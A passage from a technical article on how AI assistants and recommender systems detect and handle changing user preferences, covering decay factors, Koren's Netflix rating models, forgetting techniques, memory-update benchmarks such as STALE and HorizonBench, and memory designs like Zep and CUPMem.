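Uniform fading also works badly for recurring preferences. Suppose the accountant who wants terse answers in the spring asks for two reports a week over a 12-week tax season. With a decay factor of 0.95, the assistant's estimate gets about 70% of the way to the terse style by the end of the season. The assistant then unlearns the preference over the next 40 weeks. By the following spring, this season's reports have less than 2% of their original weight, and the assistant has to learn the preference almost from scratch.

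An assistant can lose old evidence this way even without a decay factor. In *PersonaMem-v3*, language models kept a written profile of each user and revised it as they read the user's history. They dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines at every revision. When the profile was limited to 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), 63% of the facts survived in any wording, compared with 91% at 8,192 tokens. Even with the larger limit, a profile could lose an allergy that the user mentioned once.

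### Evidence from recommender systems

Recommender systems, which predict what customers will like, have provided the largest tests of whether old evidence should count for less. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) used more than 100 million dated film ratings from about half a million Netflix customers and tried various rates of exponential decay on the older ratings. Predictions improved as the decay got weaker, and were best with no decay.

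The customers' tastes changed over the years, but they still liked much of what they had liked before. Most had also rated too few films for the system to discard any ratings. Old ratings helped the system work out which films appeal to the same people, and that knowledge stays useful when one customer's tastes change.

Koren's alternative was to keep every rating and explain it as of its date. Part of a rating depends on how generous the customer is in general, which Koren split into three:

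generosity on day *t* = stable level + slow drift + deviation on day *t* alone

A simple version of the model predicted ratings from the customer's generosity and the film's popularity, without considering individual taste. Its typical error was 0.977 stars with a constant level of generosity, 0.973 with slow drift added, and 0.961 with one-day deviations also included. The one-day deviations therefore improved predictions more than the slow drift did. These deviations could reflect a customer's mood, or someone else in the household using the account. The daily term absorbs an unusual day, so that day barely affects the stable level. When Koren also let individual tastes vary over time, the full model's error fell from 0.891 to 0.880.

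These results only partly apply to a personal assistant. Data from half a million other customers made the old ratings more valuable, and an assistant that learns from one person doesn't have that data. Koren also measured the average error over all customers, and a method that does best on average may still be slow to adjust for the few who have just had a child.

Later studies did find that forgetting helps. *Forgetting Methods for Incremental Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems* (Matuszyk, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reported better predictions on eight datasets with five forgetting techniques. A longer follow-up, *Forgetting Techniques for Stream-based Matrix Factorization in Recommender Systems* (Matuszyk, Vinagre and colleagues), compared eleven techniques against not forgetting and found significant improvements on seven of eight datasets. Matrix factorisation describes each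 customer and product by a list of numbers, and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Koren's main model also used it, but the later systems learned from each rating as it arrived.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the newer techniques don't fade everything by age. Matuszyk and colleagues want to remove obsolete evidence, which may be recent. A present for someone else, for example, is misleading evidence about the buyer from the day she buys it. One of their techniques calculates how far each new rating would shift the customer's list of numbers, and ignores the rating if the shift is much larger than usual. Another makes the same calculation but treats a large shift as a sign that the customer has changed, so it discards the earlier profile instead.

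Either conclusion can be right. A pram could be a present for a sister or the first of many purchases for the buyer's own baby, and the calculation gives the same result in both cases. The assistant needs later evidence or an explanation to tell which is true, and it shouldn't discard anything until then.

Schmitt and Spinosa (2026), in *A Novel Forgetting Technique with Random Walk Sampling*, argue that forgetting also has a practical use, because models without it keep growing. One person's history takes up little storage, but an assistant can read only a limited amount before each reply, so it has to leave out some old evidence even if it deletes none.

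### Separate rates and separate models

Giving each type of preference its own decay factor can protect lasting facts. By the rule above, a preference that changes a twentieth as often as her taste in flights should have a factor of about 0.989 and a half-life of 64 observations. That is only about four and a half times the half-life for flights, because the rule takes the square root of the hazard rate. The assistant should keep an allergy on record, without decay, until it has evidence against it.

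People also differ in how fast their preferences change. In a second model, Koren predicted a customer's rating of one film from their ratings of related films, and gave each customer a separate decay rate, so two ratings five years apart were weak evidence about each other if the customer's preferences changed quickly. With these decay rates and the other time effects, the error fell from 0.900 to 0.889. Koren still gave every past rating equal weight when fitting the model, because two films that someone liked in the same week remain related however long ago that was.

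Koren learned these rates from millions of ratings. An assistant with a few hundred observations can't learn fifty decay rates for one person, so it would have to start from typical rates for each kind of preference.

Another solution is to keep two models, one based only on recent evidence and one based on all of it. Billsus and Pazzani, in *A Hybrid User Model for News Story Classification*, built a program in the late 1990s that read news stories aloud and learned what each listener wanted to hear. Its short-term model contained only the last 100 stories the listener had rated. When a new story came in, the program looked for similar ones among the 100 and averaged their ratings, giving closer matches more weight. A single rated story about a Space Shuttle mission was enough for it to recognise the follow-ups.

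If none of the 100 was similar enough, the program used the long-term model, which drew on all the stories the listener had ever rated and about 200 hand-picked words, such as the names of countries and terms from sport and politics. The model made a prediction only if at least three of these words supported it. Otherwise, the program gave the story a low default score.

Ten people used the program for four to eight days and rated about 3,000 stories. Combining the short-term and long-term models worked better than using either alone. The short-term model was usually right when it classified a story as interesting, but it missed many interesting stories. The long-term model found more of them but made more mistakes. Eight days is too short to show whether the combined model adapts to a lasting change of interests.

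The assistant would still account for the allergy, because the program consults the long-term model when the short-term model has nothing relevant. When the assistant books a restaurant, it finds nothing relevant in recent flights, so it uses the old remark about nuts. When it books a flight, it uses the latest trips first. The weakness is that one odd week of travel can override years of evidence if the short-term model contains nothing else about travel.

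### Recalling stored contexts

If a preference returns on a schedule, the best solution is to include the calendar in the model. Koren describes how to add a separate term for each season or day of the week, although such terms didn't noticeably improve predictions of film ratings. An assistant could keep one entry for the accountant's reports in the spring and another for the rest of the year, so that neither fades while the other is in use.

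Without a schedule, the assistant has to recognise a returning context from the evidence. FLORA3 does this by storing its rules whenever they are stable. When it detects possible drift, it finds the stored set that best fits the examples now in its window. It adjusts that set to those examples, because an old context rarely returns in exactly the same form, and adopts the result if it is simpler than the current rules.

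Widmer and Kubat tested FLORA3 on a cycle of three rules that repeated three times. From the first repetition on, it recovered faster than FLORA2 after nearly every change. But it did worse than FLORA2 when the third rule first appeared, because it sometimes reused an old rule that didn't apply. It also wasn't given the number of rules, and usually stored four to seven instead of three.

When it works, recalling a stored pattern can be much faster than learning it again. Suppose the man whose mother has a relapsing illness accepts 60% of suggested trips when she is well and 5% when she is ill. Three refusals in a row are about 13 times as likely when she is ill as when she is well. An assistant that has stored both patterns then has good reason to suspect a relapse, while an average with a decay factor of 0.95 has moved only 14% of the way to the new rate. The assistant also keeps the pattern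 for the good months, so it can return to it when he starts travelling again.

### Two averages and a trigger

The Preference-Aware Memory Update method, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2025, combines a window, exponential decay and a change detector. This is the system that tracks tone, length and other features of a chatbot's style, and suspects a change when the average over recent turns moves away from the slower, exponentially decayed average over the whole history. It also uses the two averages to set the style of the next reply. For each preference, it calculates

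*m* · recent average + (1 − *m*) · slow average

where *m* sets how much the recent turns count. It then puts the result into words and adds them to the prompt. For example, density of information is the number of separate facts in a reply divided by its number of words, and the system describes a density below 0.33 as "sparse" and one above 0.66 as "dense".

The two averages complement each other, as the travel example shows. With a window of ten proposals and a decay factor of 0.98, the window's expected average ten proposals after the birth is 40% and the slow average is between 15% and 16%, a gap of more than 24 points. If the rejection rate instead climbs evenly from 10% to 40% over two years, the expected gap stays near 6 points. This is less than the window's random variation, so the trigger would probably miss the change. Missing it matters little, because the slow average is only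 about 7 points behind the current rejection rate.

Sun and colleagues added the method to four existing memory systems and tested them on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. The gains were largest on questions about time. With one 7-billion-parameter language model, the best of the four improved from 17.6 to 23.2 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. All gains were below two points on questions about a single session, and one system got worse with one of the models on questions that required several sessions.

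These tests provide little evidence that the method tracks changing preferences, since most of the questions are about what happened in a conversation and have one correct answer regardless of the style the user prefers. Sun and colleagues also tested a version that fixed the preferences at their average over the first five turns. With this version, three of the four systems kept more than half of their improvement on the questions about time. Removing the trigger lowered scores more, but it also returned the system to fixed reply templates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detecting change.

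The only direct test of change is a scripted five-turn conversation in which the user first asks for something short and funny, then announces a serious task and asks for more detail. The method responded at once. Ten human raters gave its reply 4.5 out of 5 for fitting the user's preferences, compared with 2.2 for the same model without the method. But the user had stated the change, so the assistant could have found it by reading the message. The task had also changed, so the user may still want short jokes, and a system that overwrites "brief" with "detailed" would make the next joke too long. A change that nobody announces is harder to detect, and the delay in detecting it would depend on the window, the decay factor and the threshold, for which Sun and colleagues give no values.

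### Passing and lasting interests

*PersonaMem-v3* traced how interests developed in more than a million social-media interactions, such as likes, skips and lingering views. Of 1,554 sustained trajectories, 77% were interests the user kept returning to, 13% were fading, 8% were emerging and about 1% were short-lived bursts.

The 1% figure is probably too low for an assistant to rely on. The data cover only 30 days, and selecting sustained trajectories may have left out many brief interests. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset also pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and samples each of its 200 "users" from such a pool. One person's apparent loss of interest could therefore partly be a change in whose behaviour was sampled.

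*PersonaMem-v3* requires much less evidence for a short-term interest than for a long-term preference. Each explicit action that supports an interest, such as a like, scores 1 point, and each implicit one, such as watching a video to the end, scores half a point. A short-term interest needs 3 points. A long-term preference needs 20 if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit. These thresholds suit a busy social-media feed, but at two decisions a week, the travel assistant would need at least ten weeks to reach 20, even if every decision supported the same preference.

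Systems often fail to drop a short-term interest once it is over. *PersonaMem-v3* tested this with questions that a user might ask after a trip or purchase was over. The language model GPT-5.5 relied on the expired interest in 26% of cases when it worked from a written profile that it kept revising. Coding agents that searched the full history did so in 37% to 40% of cases. With Mem0, a memory product that stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the question, the rate was 51%. Similarity doesn't decline with time, so a note about planning a cruise matches a question about holidays just as well a year later. A date on the note doesn't help if the system doesn't use it when choosing what to retrieve.

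*PersonaMem-v3* recommends treating a burst as a passing episode unless later evidence supports a lasting change. An assistant could store the burst as a tentative entry with a low decay factor, and an end date if one is obvious. The older entry should stay unchanged, and the tentative one should affect only requests on its own subject. The interactions within a burst aren't independent, so together they should count for little more than one observation. Koren's daily term similarly keeps one unusual day from shifting the stable level.

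The best evidence that an interest will last comes after the occasion for it has passed. If a man searches for cruises thirty times in one week in June, he may just be planning a holiday. If he takes the cruise in August and searches again in October, that one search is better evidence of a lasting interest than the thirty in June.

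## Inferring a change from events the person mentions

The methods described so far all count things, such as rejected flights, ratings or searches for cruises. If a user mentions that she has broken her leg, a counting method won't detect the change until she has turned down several cycling routes. A language model can use general knowledge to infer that she won't be cycling to work for a while, so in principle it can stop assuming that she cycles as soon as it reads the message, and resume once her leg has healed.

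A *stated change* is one the principal announces ("I've given up cycling to work"). An *implied change* is one she never announces but that follows from something she says or does. *STALE* sets two conditions for an implied change. The new message must be incompatible with the old entry, given ordinary knowledge of the world, and no message since that entry may have negated it, corrected it or marked it as outdated.

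These changes come in two types. In a *same-attribute change*, the earlier and later messages are about the same attribute. For example, a user who said he lived in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities in his new apartment in Portland, without saying that he has left Seattle. In a *knock-on change*, the new message is about a different attribute. A broken leg, for example, is a fact about health, but it casts doubt on an entry about commuting. The assistant has to infer this link because the conversation doesn't state it.

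### What an event adds to the evidence

Few events settle a question as firmly as a broken leg does. A woman who has a baby may or may not start to want direct flights. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the event with her later choices. Each choice multiplies the odds that her preference has changed by how much more likely that choice is if it has. She rejects 40% of proposals after a change and 10% without one, so two rejections in a row give

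new odds = old odds × (0.40 / 0.10)² = old odds × 16

In the survey data from *HorizonBench*, 17.5% of events shifted people's preferences. Suppose the birth had the same chance of changing her preference. The odds then start at 0.175 / 0.825, or 0.21, and two rejections raise them to 3.4, a probability of 77%. If the assistant knows of no event and starts from 1%, the same two rejections raise the probability to only 14%.

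| Probability of a change before any rejection | After one rejection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no known event) | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 7.6% (one preference linked to an event) | 25% | 57% | 84% |
| 17.5% (the event changed a group of preferences) | 46% | 77% | 93% |

For a single preference, the 7.6% in the middle row is the better starting point.

Going from 1% to 17.5% multiplies the odds by 21, so hearing about the birth is slightly stronger evidence than two rejections. The event also suggests what has changed, which the rejections alone don't. News of a baby makes it more plausible that she wants direct flights, while news that she had lost her job would suggest she is short of money.

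All this depends on the assistant connecting the baby with flights. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether language models make such connections.

### Recognising that an entry no longer holds

*STALE*, published in May 2026, contains 400 scenarios, 200 of each type. For each scenario, language models wrote an old message and a new one that undermines it, and human reviewers edited or discarded pairs that didn't work. Each pair is hidden in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens in all.

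The tested model then answers three kinds of question, each in a separate call. A direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. A false-premise question assumes the old entry is still true, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A practical request, such as how to get to the office tomorrow, mentions neither message. Another language model marks the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 95.8% of a sample of 240.

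The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for same-attribute changes and then for knock-on changes. *STALE* ran LightMem, a memory system, with GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
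| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the plain models, recognised 92% of same-attribute changes when asked directly, but resisted the outdated premise in a request in only 30% of cases. In one example, LightMem correctly answered that a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but when a request assumed that the user still lived in Seattle, its reply began with advice about Seattle. These low scores may partly reflect how the test frames its questions, as discussed in a later section.

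Knock-on changes were harder for nearly every system, and became harder as the chain of consequences grew. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) scored systems on finding the right entries to invalidate, penalising both missed entries and wrong ones. Given the full history, the score was 72.5 out of 100 when the outdated entry was one step from the change, 57.8 at two steps and 42.6 at three or more. Retrieval with time decay, which favours recent messages much as the previous section's methods do, scored 24.6 at one step and 7.2 at three or more. The benchmark has only 40 such cases.

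To find out where the inference fails, *STALE* examined attention weights, which measure how much a language model draws on each earlier part of a text while it processes a later part. It tested Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on up to 20 scenarios in each group. Both models attended clearly more to the old and new conversations than to the unrelated ones next to them while processing the question. But they attended to the old conversation hardly more than to its unrelated neighbours while processing the new one.

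There is little sign, then, that the models connected the broken leg with the commute before a question arrived. On practical requests, correct answers tended to coincide with more attention to the new conversation relative to the old one, especially in the middle layers. Attention might also explain why false premises mislead the models so effectively, since a question that mentions cycling points back to the old conversation. But the analysis left out false-premise questions because the models got too few of them right. Attention weights also don't show what caused an answer.

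LightMem showed a similar pattern. When new evidence arrived, LightMem included the old entry among the three memories it recalled in 60.5% of cases, but it identified only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. For practical requests, it retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time but still failed in 78.6% of those cases. A prototype called CUPMem, which determines what to do with old entries as soon as new evidence arrives, scored 68.0% with the same language model.

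Later studies with newer models also found a gap. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios, using extracts from each history. It scored 39.5%, or 37.5% when graded by the benchmark's own judge. These scores aren't directly comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, because the extracts contained both halves of the evidence in only 58% of scenarios.

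Sun and He also had GPT-5.5 check draft replies for outdated assumptions. It caught them in 88% of answers to direct questions and in all the answers to false-premise questions, but in only 38% of answers to practical requests. A list of ideas for a weekend around Seattle doesn't include the claim "you live in Seattle", so a checker that only examines the draft's claims misses the assumption. It helps to list what has changed about the user and check whether the draft fits each current fact. A method built around this raised the score to 73.6%.

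Comparing memories and events in pairs also helps. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang et al., 2026) adapted the knock-on scenarios so that an agent rejoins a team after an absence. Its method first looks for events that might undermine a stored memory, then checks each suspicious pair separately. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8% with this method and 70.3% with the best simpler alternative. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved from 26.9% to 54.4%. The method used about 2.3 times as many tokens.

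### When an event changes a taste

The November 2026 version of *HorizonBench* tests changes that are less clear-cut than a broken leg. Its generator keeps a graph of each simulated user's preferences that links related ones, such as diet and choice of restaurant. To change a user's preferences, a language model writes an event and new values for two to five linked preferences. A short conversation then mentions the event but not the new values.

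One simulated user runs an Asian restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes comforting replies with stories and imagery. Several events follow, including a fire at the restaurant, and by the end she prefers step-by-step plans. When she asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the tested model has to choose among five replies, including one that tells a story and one that gives a three-step plan.

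These 4,245 questions cover 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging 163,000 tokens. The preference has changed in 59% of the questions, and most of those include the old preference as a wrong option.

Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate at 52.8%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing. All 25 were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they answered wrongly on changed preferences, they chose the old value 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options.

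*HorizonBench* ran a smaller, more informative test on two newer models. For 200 questions, it cut the history down to the conversations that expressed the old value, the one about the event, and any later ones that expressed the new value. It then added a sentence in which the user states the change.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
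| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on past conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Neither model did better with the shorter history, so finding the evidence in a long text wasn't the main obstacle. Adding a sentence that stated the change helped by 22 and 11 points, and a paraphrase that didn't name the new value worked about as well. With only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the old value 76 times, more than half of its errors. Stating the change corrected 33 of those answers.

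GPT-6 Astra still got half of the questions wrong when the user had stated the change. Part of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than inferring the change, such as matching a reply to a preference. When reading one reply at a time, each model identified the preference behind the reply in about 82% of cases.

### Why retrieval misses the event

Many memory systems retrieve the passages most similar to the current question. This works badly here because a conversation about a birth has little in common with a request for a flight to Rome. The closest matches are old conversations about flights, which contain the outdated preference.

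*HorizonBench* replaced the full history with ten retrieved messages, and accuracy on changed preferences fell for all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 52.1% to 42.2% when retrieval matched words, and to between 40% and 41% when it compared meaning. The share of errors that used the old preference rose from about 30% to between 37% and 47%.

The generator records which conversation contains each event, so *HorizonBench* could also check whether retrieval had found that conversation. Word matching found it for 18.5% of questions, whereas a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

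Storing conversations as memories doesn't solve the problem either. A system that records only what each message states will add the birth without updating the entry about flights. *MemDerive* (2026) found that memory systems updated 82.4% of answers when a new record stated the change, but only 41.1% when the change was implied. Searching the raw records updated 63.1% of answers for implied changes. The 82.4% figure is rough because only 18 of the 106 changes were stated.

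*HorizonBench* concludes that selecting parts of the history cannot supply evidence that the history only implies. This applies to the new preference, but the history does contain the event, so a system can search for it directly. Sun and He reserve part of the retrieved text for messages that look like life events or other updates, whatever the question is about. They then look for earlier statements that each update might undermine. On their development scenarios, this raised the rate of finding both the update and the earlier statement from 12.5% to 70.8%. The travel assistant could likewise retrieve the message about the birth for every request, even those unrelated to babies.

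### How far to trust the benchmarks

Both benchmarks use invented people. In *HorizonBench*, the "correct" new preference is whatever a language model decided the event would lead to. For 60 questions, three annotators checked the answer key by reading the conversation about the event and choosing among the five possible values. A majority agreed with the key on 86.7% of the questions, and all three agreed with it on 70%. The key is debatable for about one question in seven, but this doesn't explain the models' failures. On the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the key, the 25 models answered 29.9% correctly on average.

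The annotators knew which preference was in question, though, and had to say what it was after the event. Deciding whether an event has changed a preference is a separate problem. Most events in real people's lives don't change most of their preferences, so an assistant that keeps the old value after hearing about an event will usually be right. Some of the failures the benchmark counts could be reasonable caution. Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so a system that treated all old entries as unreliable could do well on the direct questions.

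The absolute scores in *HorizonBench* also depend on a filter, which kept only questions that five models all got wrong without seeing the history. This removes questions with an obvious answer, and it is why models can score below chance. Four of those five models are among the 25 in the main test. When only three of the five had to be wrong, average accuracy rose by about 12 points. The 52.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often an assistant would serve a real user correctly.

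The filter matters less for comparisons within the benchmark, but some of these are weak too. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones. The 2.7-point gap (calculated before rounding) is statistically reliable, but most errors must have other causes. The tendency to choose old values also comes almost entirely from questions written by OpenAI's o3, where old values made up 38.2% of errors. They made up 25.7% of errors on questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those written by Gemini 3 Flash, about what chance would give.

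The test with the added sentence avoids most of these problems because it compares the same questions with and without a stated change. The result also doesn't depend on o3's writing, because on the questions that Gemini 3 Flash wrote, the sentence added 24 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Gemini 4 Argon. This test is the best evidence that current models miss implied changes they could use if someone stated them.

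### Why models update too little

One possible explanation is that language models are bad at Bayesian reasoning. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), using a task much like the travel example. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one a simulated user had chosen. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. An ideal assistant keeps a probability for each of 624 possible sets of preferences and updates all the probabilities after every choice.

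Most of the language models improved little after the first round, and extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help much. Qiu and colleagues then trained three smaller models to imitate the ideal assistant, including its early wrong guesses. This worked better than training them on the user's actual choices, probably because the guesses show how uncertain an assistant should be at each stage. The models in this study are now old, and the users' preferences never changed.

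In more recent work, some models updated too little and others too much. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed open models a series of coin flips. The smaller models often kept their estimates too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The larger models were also better at identifying a film viewer's type, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of the viewer's ratings. *STALE* found a similar gap between recognising a change and acting on it.

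*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models choosing biochemical experiments overreacted to new data rather than clinging to their initial beliefs. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order shouldn't affect the verdict. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates followed Bayes' rule less closely as an interaction went on, which is a bad sign for an assistant that works with someone for months.

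Arithmetic is probably not the obstacle for the best models. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities when the problem was well specified, and stayed consistent over more than ten observations.

In a well-specified problem the possible explanations are given, but a conversation about a new baby doesn't suggest that the mother's taste in flights has changed, so the assistant has to think of that itself. If thinking of the possible change is the main difficulty, that would explain the weak attention between old and new conversations, and the improvement when Xiong and colleagues checked memories against events in pairs.

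This explains the results for the notes that GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote less well. *HorizonBench* instructed both models to record any preference that had changed and why, but they did worse with their notes than with the conversations. A general instruction to look for changes may not be enough when an event could affect any of dozens of preferences. The assistant may have to check each preference, for example by considering whether someone with a new baby would still want the cheapest fare if it involved a connection.

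### Reading too much into an event

An assistant that checks every preference in this way will infer some changes that haven't happened. Suppose the birth could affect ten of the woman's preferences and each has a 7.6% chance of having changed. If the assistant revised all ten, it would be mistaken in about nine cases on average.

The assistant's guesses may also be stereotypes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorts models' inferences by how well the user's own words support them. A model can fairly infer that a user who describes a climbing trip as amazing enjoys climbing. One model relied on a stereotype when it inferred that a software engineer's apartment had a modern and functional design. Another inference, with no basis at all, was that a user who had mentioned climbing and a cat was looking to meet someone with the same passion for adventure.

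Such guesses can affect advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) found that models were more likely to tell introverted users than extroverted ones to skip a social event. An assistant might similarly stop telling the new mother about conferences abroad, although she has said nothing about travelling less.

A benchmark's answer key can infer too much from an event. In one example from *STALE*, a user who had got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by the dry heat, in a boot. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday in Arizona. The marking rules allow for some doubt, since an answer to the direct question passes if it acknowledges that the user may no longer live in Portland.

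Sun and He measured how often a checker wrongly declares a valid entry outdated. An earlier version of their method caught 97.5% of real changes but raised false alarms in 5% to 58% of cases where nothing had changed, depending on the kind of case. The later version reduced false alarms to at most 5% but caught 87.5% of real changes. Some benchmarks can't measure false alarms. *PACMI* (2026) acknowledges that its test has no entries that are linked to a change but remain valid, so a system isn't penalized for invalidating everything connected to an event.

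Using the event to set a starting probability of a change limits the harm from a wrong guess, because later choices can correct it. The new mother accepts 25% of connecting flights if her preference has changed and 85% if it hasn't. If the assistant starts with a 17.5% probability that it has changed and she accepts one connection, that probability falls to 6%. But if the assistant shows her only direct flights from the day she mentions the baby, every booking will seem to confirm a change that may not have happened.

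## Correcting the record: retire, replace or mark as unknown

After an assistant receives evidence that an entry is outdated, it still has to stop using the entry. LightMem, the memory system that *STALE* examined most closely, usually failed at this step. When a question asked about the old entry or assumed that it was still true, LightMem retrieved the new evidence in 77.5% of cases. But of the old entries it recalled, it had flagged only 3.3% for an update. Both versions stayed in memory, and the old one ranked first in searches for 88.2% of direct questions, compared with 5.2% for the new evidence.

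Even with the new evidence retrieved, the system answered 56.1% of direct questions and 99.0% of questions with a false premise incorrectly. In one scenario, a user who used to see friends two nights a week has started working night shifts and has only one free evening. When asked whether the user could commit to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday, LightMem correctly advised against it. When asked to schedule the two weekly meetups with friends, it mentioned the night shifts but still went along with the request. The memory was the same in both cases, so the wording of the question determined which entry it followed.

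### Adding, overwriting, dating and marking

The simplest design is *append-only* memory, which adds each new observation beside the old ones and relies on search to pick the right one. Koh reports in *The Memory Problem Isn't Retrieval* that the most widely used memory products have moved towards this design. Append-only memory loses no evidence, but it allows the kind of failure seen in LightMem.

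A *last-write-wins* memory keeps one value for each *key*, a label for what the entry is about, such as "way of commuting". A new value overwrites the old one. This works well when the user states the new value, but a single misunderstood remark can erase a correct entry, and the assistant can't restore an old preference if the user returns to it.

A third design dates its entries. Many memory systems already timestamp each memory, but *Time and Space* (2026) distinguishes this timestamp from a *validity interval*, the period during which a fact was true. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial system that stores four times for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system recorded it and when the system marked it as invalid. A language model compares each new fact with related older ones. If two facts contradict each other and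 their periods overlap, Zep sets the older fact's end time to the newer fact's start time.

Suppose a man mentions on 20 June that he started a new job two weeks ago. Zep can end the entry for his old job on 6 June and separately record that the information arrived on 20 June. A developer can then look up what the assistant did between those dates, such as sending a parcel to his old office. The system in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) also keeps both dates and never physically deletes an old version. But it typically uses the date of the conversation as the date a fact became true, so it would date his job change two weeks too late.

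Dates don't help unless the system detects the contradiction. Zep compares a new fact only with facts that are similar in meaning, so it may never compare a user's broken leg with their bike commute. On *STALE* it scored 6.0% overall, below the 8.7% that the same language model scored without it. Rasmussen and colleagues, who work for the company that makes Zep, found accuracy gains of up to 18.5% on LongMemEval, but that benchmark tests only contradictions that the user states explicitly.

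The fourth design gives each entry a status, such as active, stale or unknown, and lets the assistant rely only on active entries. "Unknown" means that the old value is probably wrong but nobody has supplied a new one, a case that a validity interval handles badly. The table shows how each design would treat the entry "cycles to work".

| Design | After "I take the bus to work now" | After "I broke my leg" |
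|---|---|---|
| Append only | Both entries stay in use | The cycling entry stays in use |
| Last write wins | The bus replaces the bike, and the old value is lost | The injury has a different key, so the cycling entry stays in use |
| Validity intervals | The cycling entry gets an end date | The same, if the system connects the leg with the bike |
| Status marks | The cycling entry becomes stale and the bus entry active | The way of commuting becomes unknown, if the system makes the connection |

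Systems also differ in when they resolve a conflict. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), APEX-MEM stores everything and works out what is current when a question comes in, while the CUPMem prototype from *STALE* revises old entries as soon as it receives new evidence. Deciding early prevents a leading question from influencing the decision. But a wrong decision affects every later answer, so the system needs to keep the original evidence to be able to reverse it.

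### How CUPMem revises old entries

CUPMem sorts what it knows about a user into ten areas of life, such as health or finance, each with several slots. Some slots hold a single current value, such as the user's home city, and others can hold several at once. After each conversation, it goes through these steps:

1. It picks out statements about the user's current situation, ignores purely historical remarks, and assigns each statement to a slot.
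2. It compares each statement with existing entries in the same slot, then adds a new entry, refines or replaces an old one, or does nothing.
3. It searches for knock-on effects. A language model predicts which other areas the change could affect, and CUPMem collects the entries stored there. It also searches the rest of its memory for a limited number of others.
4. A language model judges each old entry it has collected. It can keep the entry, mark it as stale, replace it, or mark the slot as unknown.

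CUPMem identifies what a question assumes and checks those assumptions against the marks. It bases its answer on active entries and uses stale ones only as background.

In the example of the broken leg, CUPMem would file the injury under health, predict that it affects transport, and so check the cycling entry. The injury rules out cycling but doesn't show whether the user now takes a bus or works from home, so the entry should be marked "unknown". If the user then asks for a bike maintenance plan because she rides every day, the mark should stop the assistant from accepting that premise.

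With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% overall on *STALE*, but its results varied widely by type of question. It answered about 90% of direct questions correctly, and it resisted 78% of false premises for same-attribute changes and 75% for knock-on changes. On practical requests, it scored only 32% and 43% for the same two kinds of change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without any memory system.

Part of the weakness may come from the grading. Replies fail under the grading rules if they are too generic, and an assistant that knows only that someone's way of commuting is "unknown" may well give a generic answer about getting to work. The automatic grader was also strict, rejecting one in six of the replies to practical requests that human graders accepted. But neither explains all of the gap. Blocking an outdated entry prevents one kind of mistake, but a good plan also has to use the new information,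 which GPT-4o-mini may do poorly because it is a small, old model.

CUPMem costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem. It also relies on a fixed list of slots, so it may miss a change in something the list doesn't cover. *STALE* doesn't test how often CUPMem would retire an entry that was still right.

If the assistant marked the new mother's fare preference as unknown as soon as she mentioned the baby, it would probably discard a correct entry, since the chance that her preference had changed is only about 7.6% at that point. It would do better to store this probability with the entry, update it as evidence arrives, and mark the entry as unknown when the probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, that would happen after she rejected a second flight.

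### Counting contradictions

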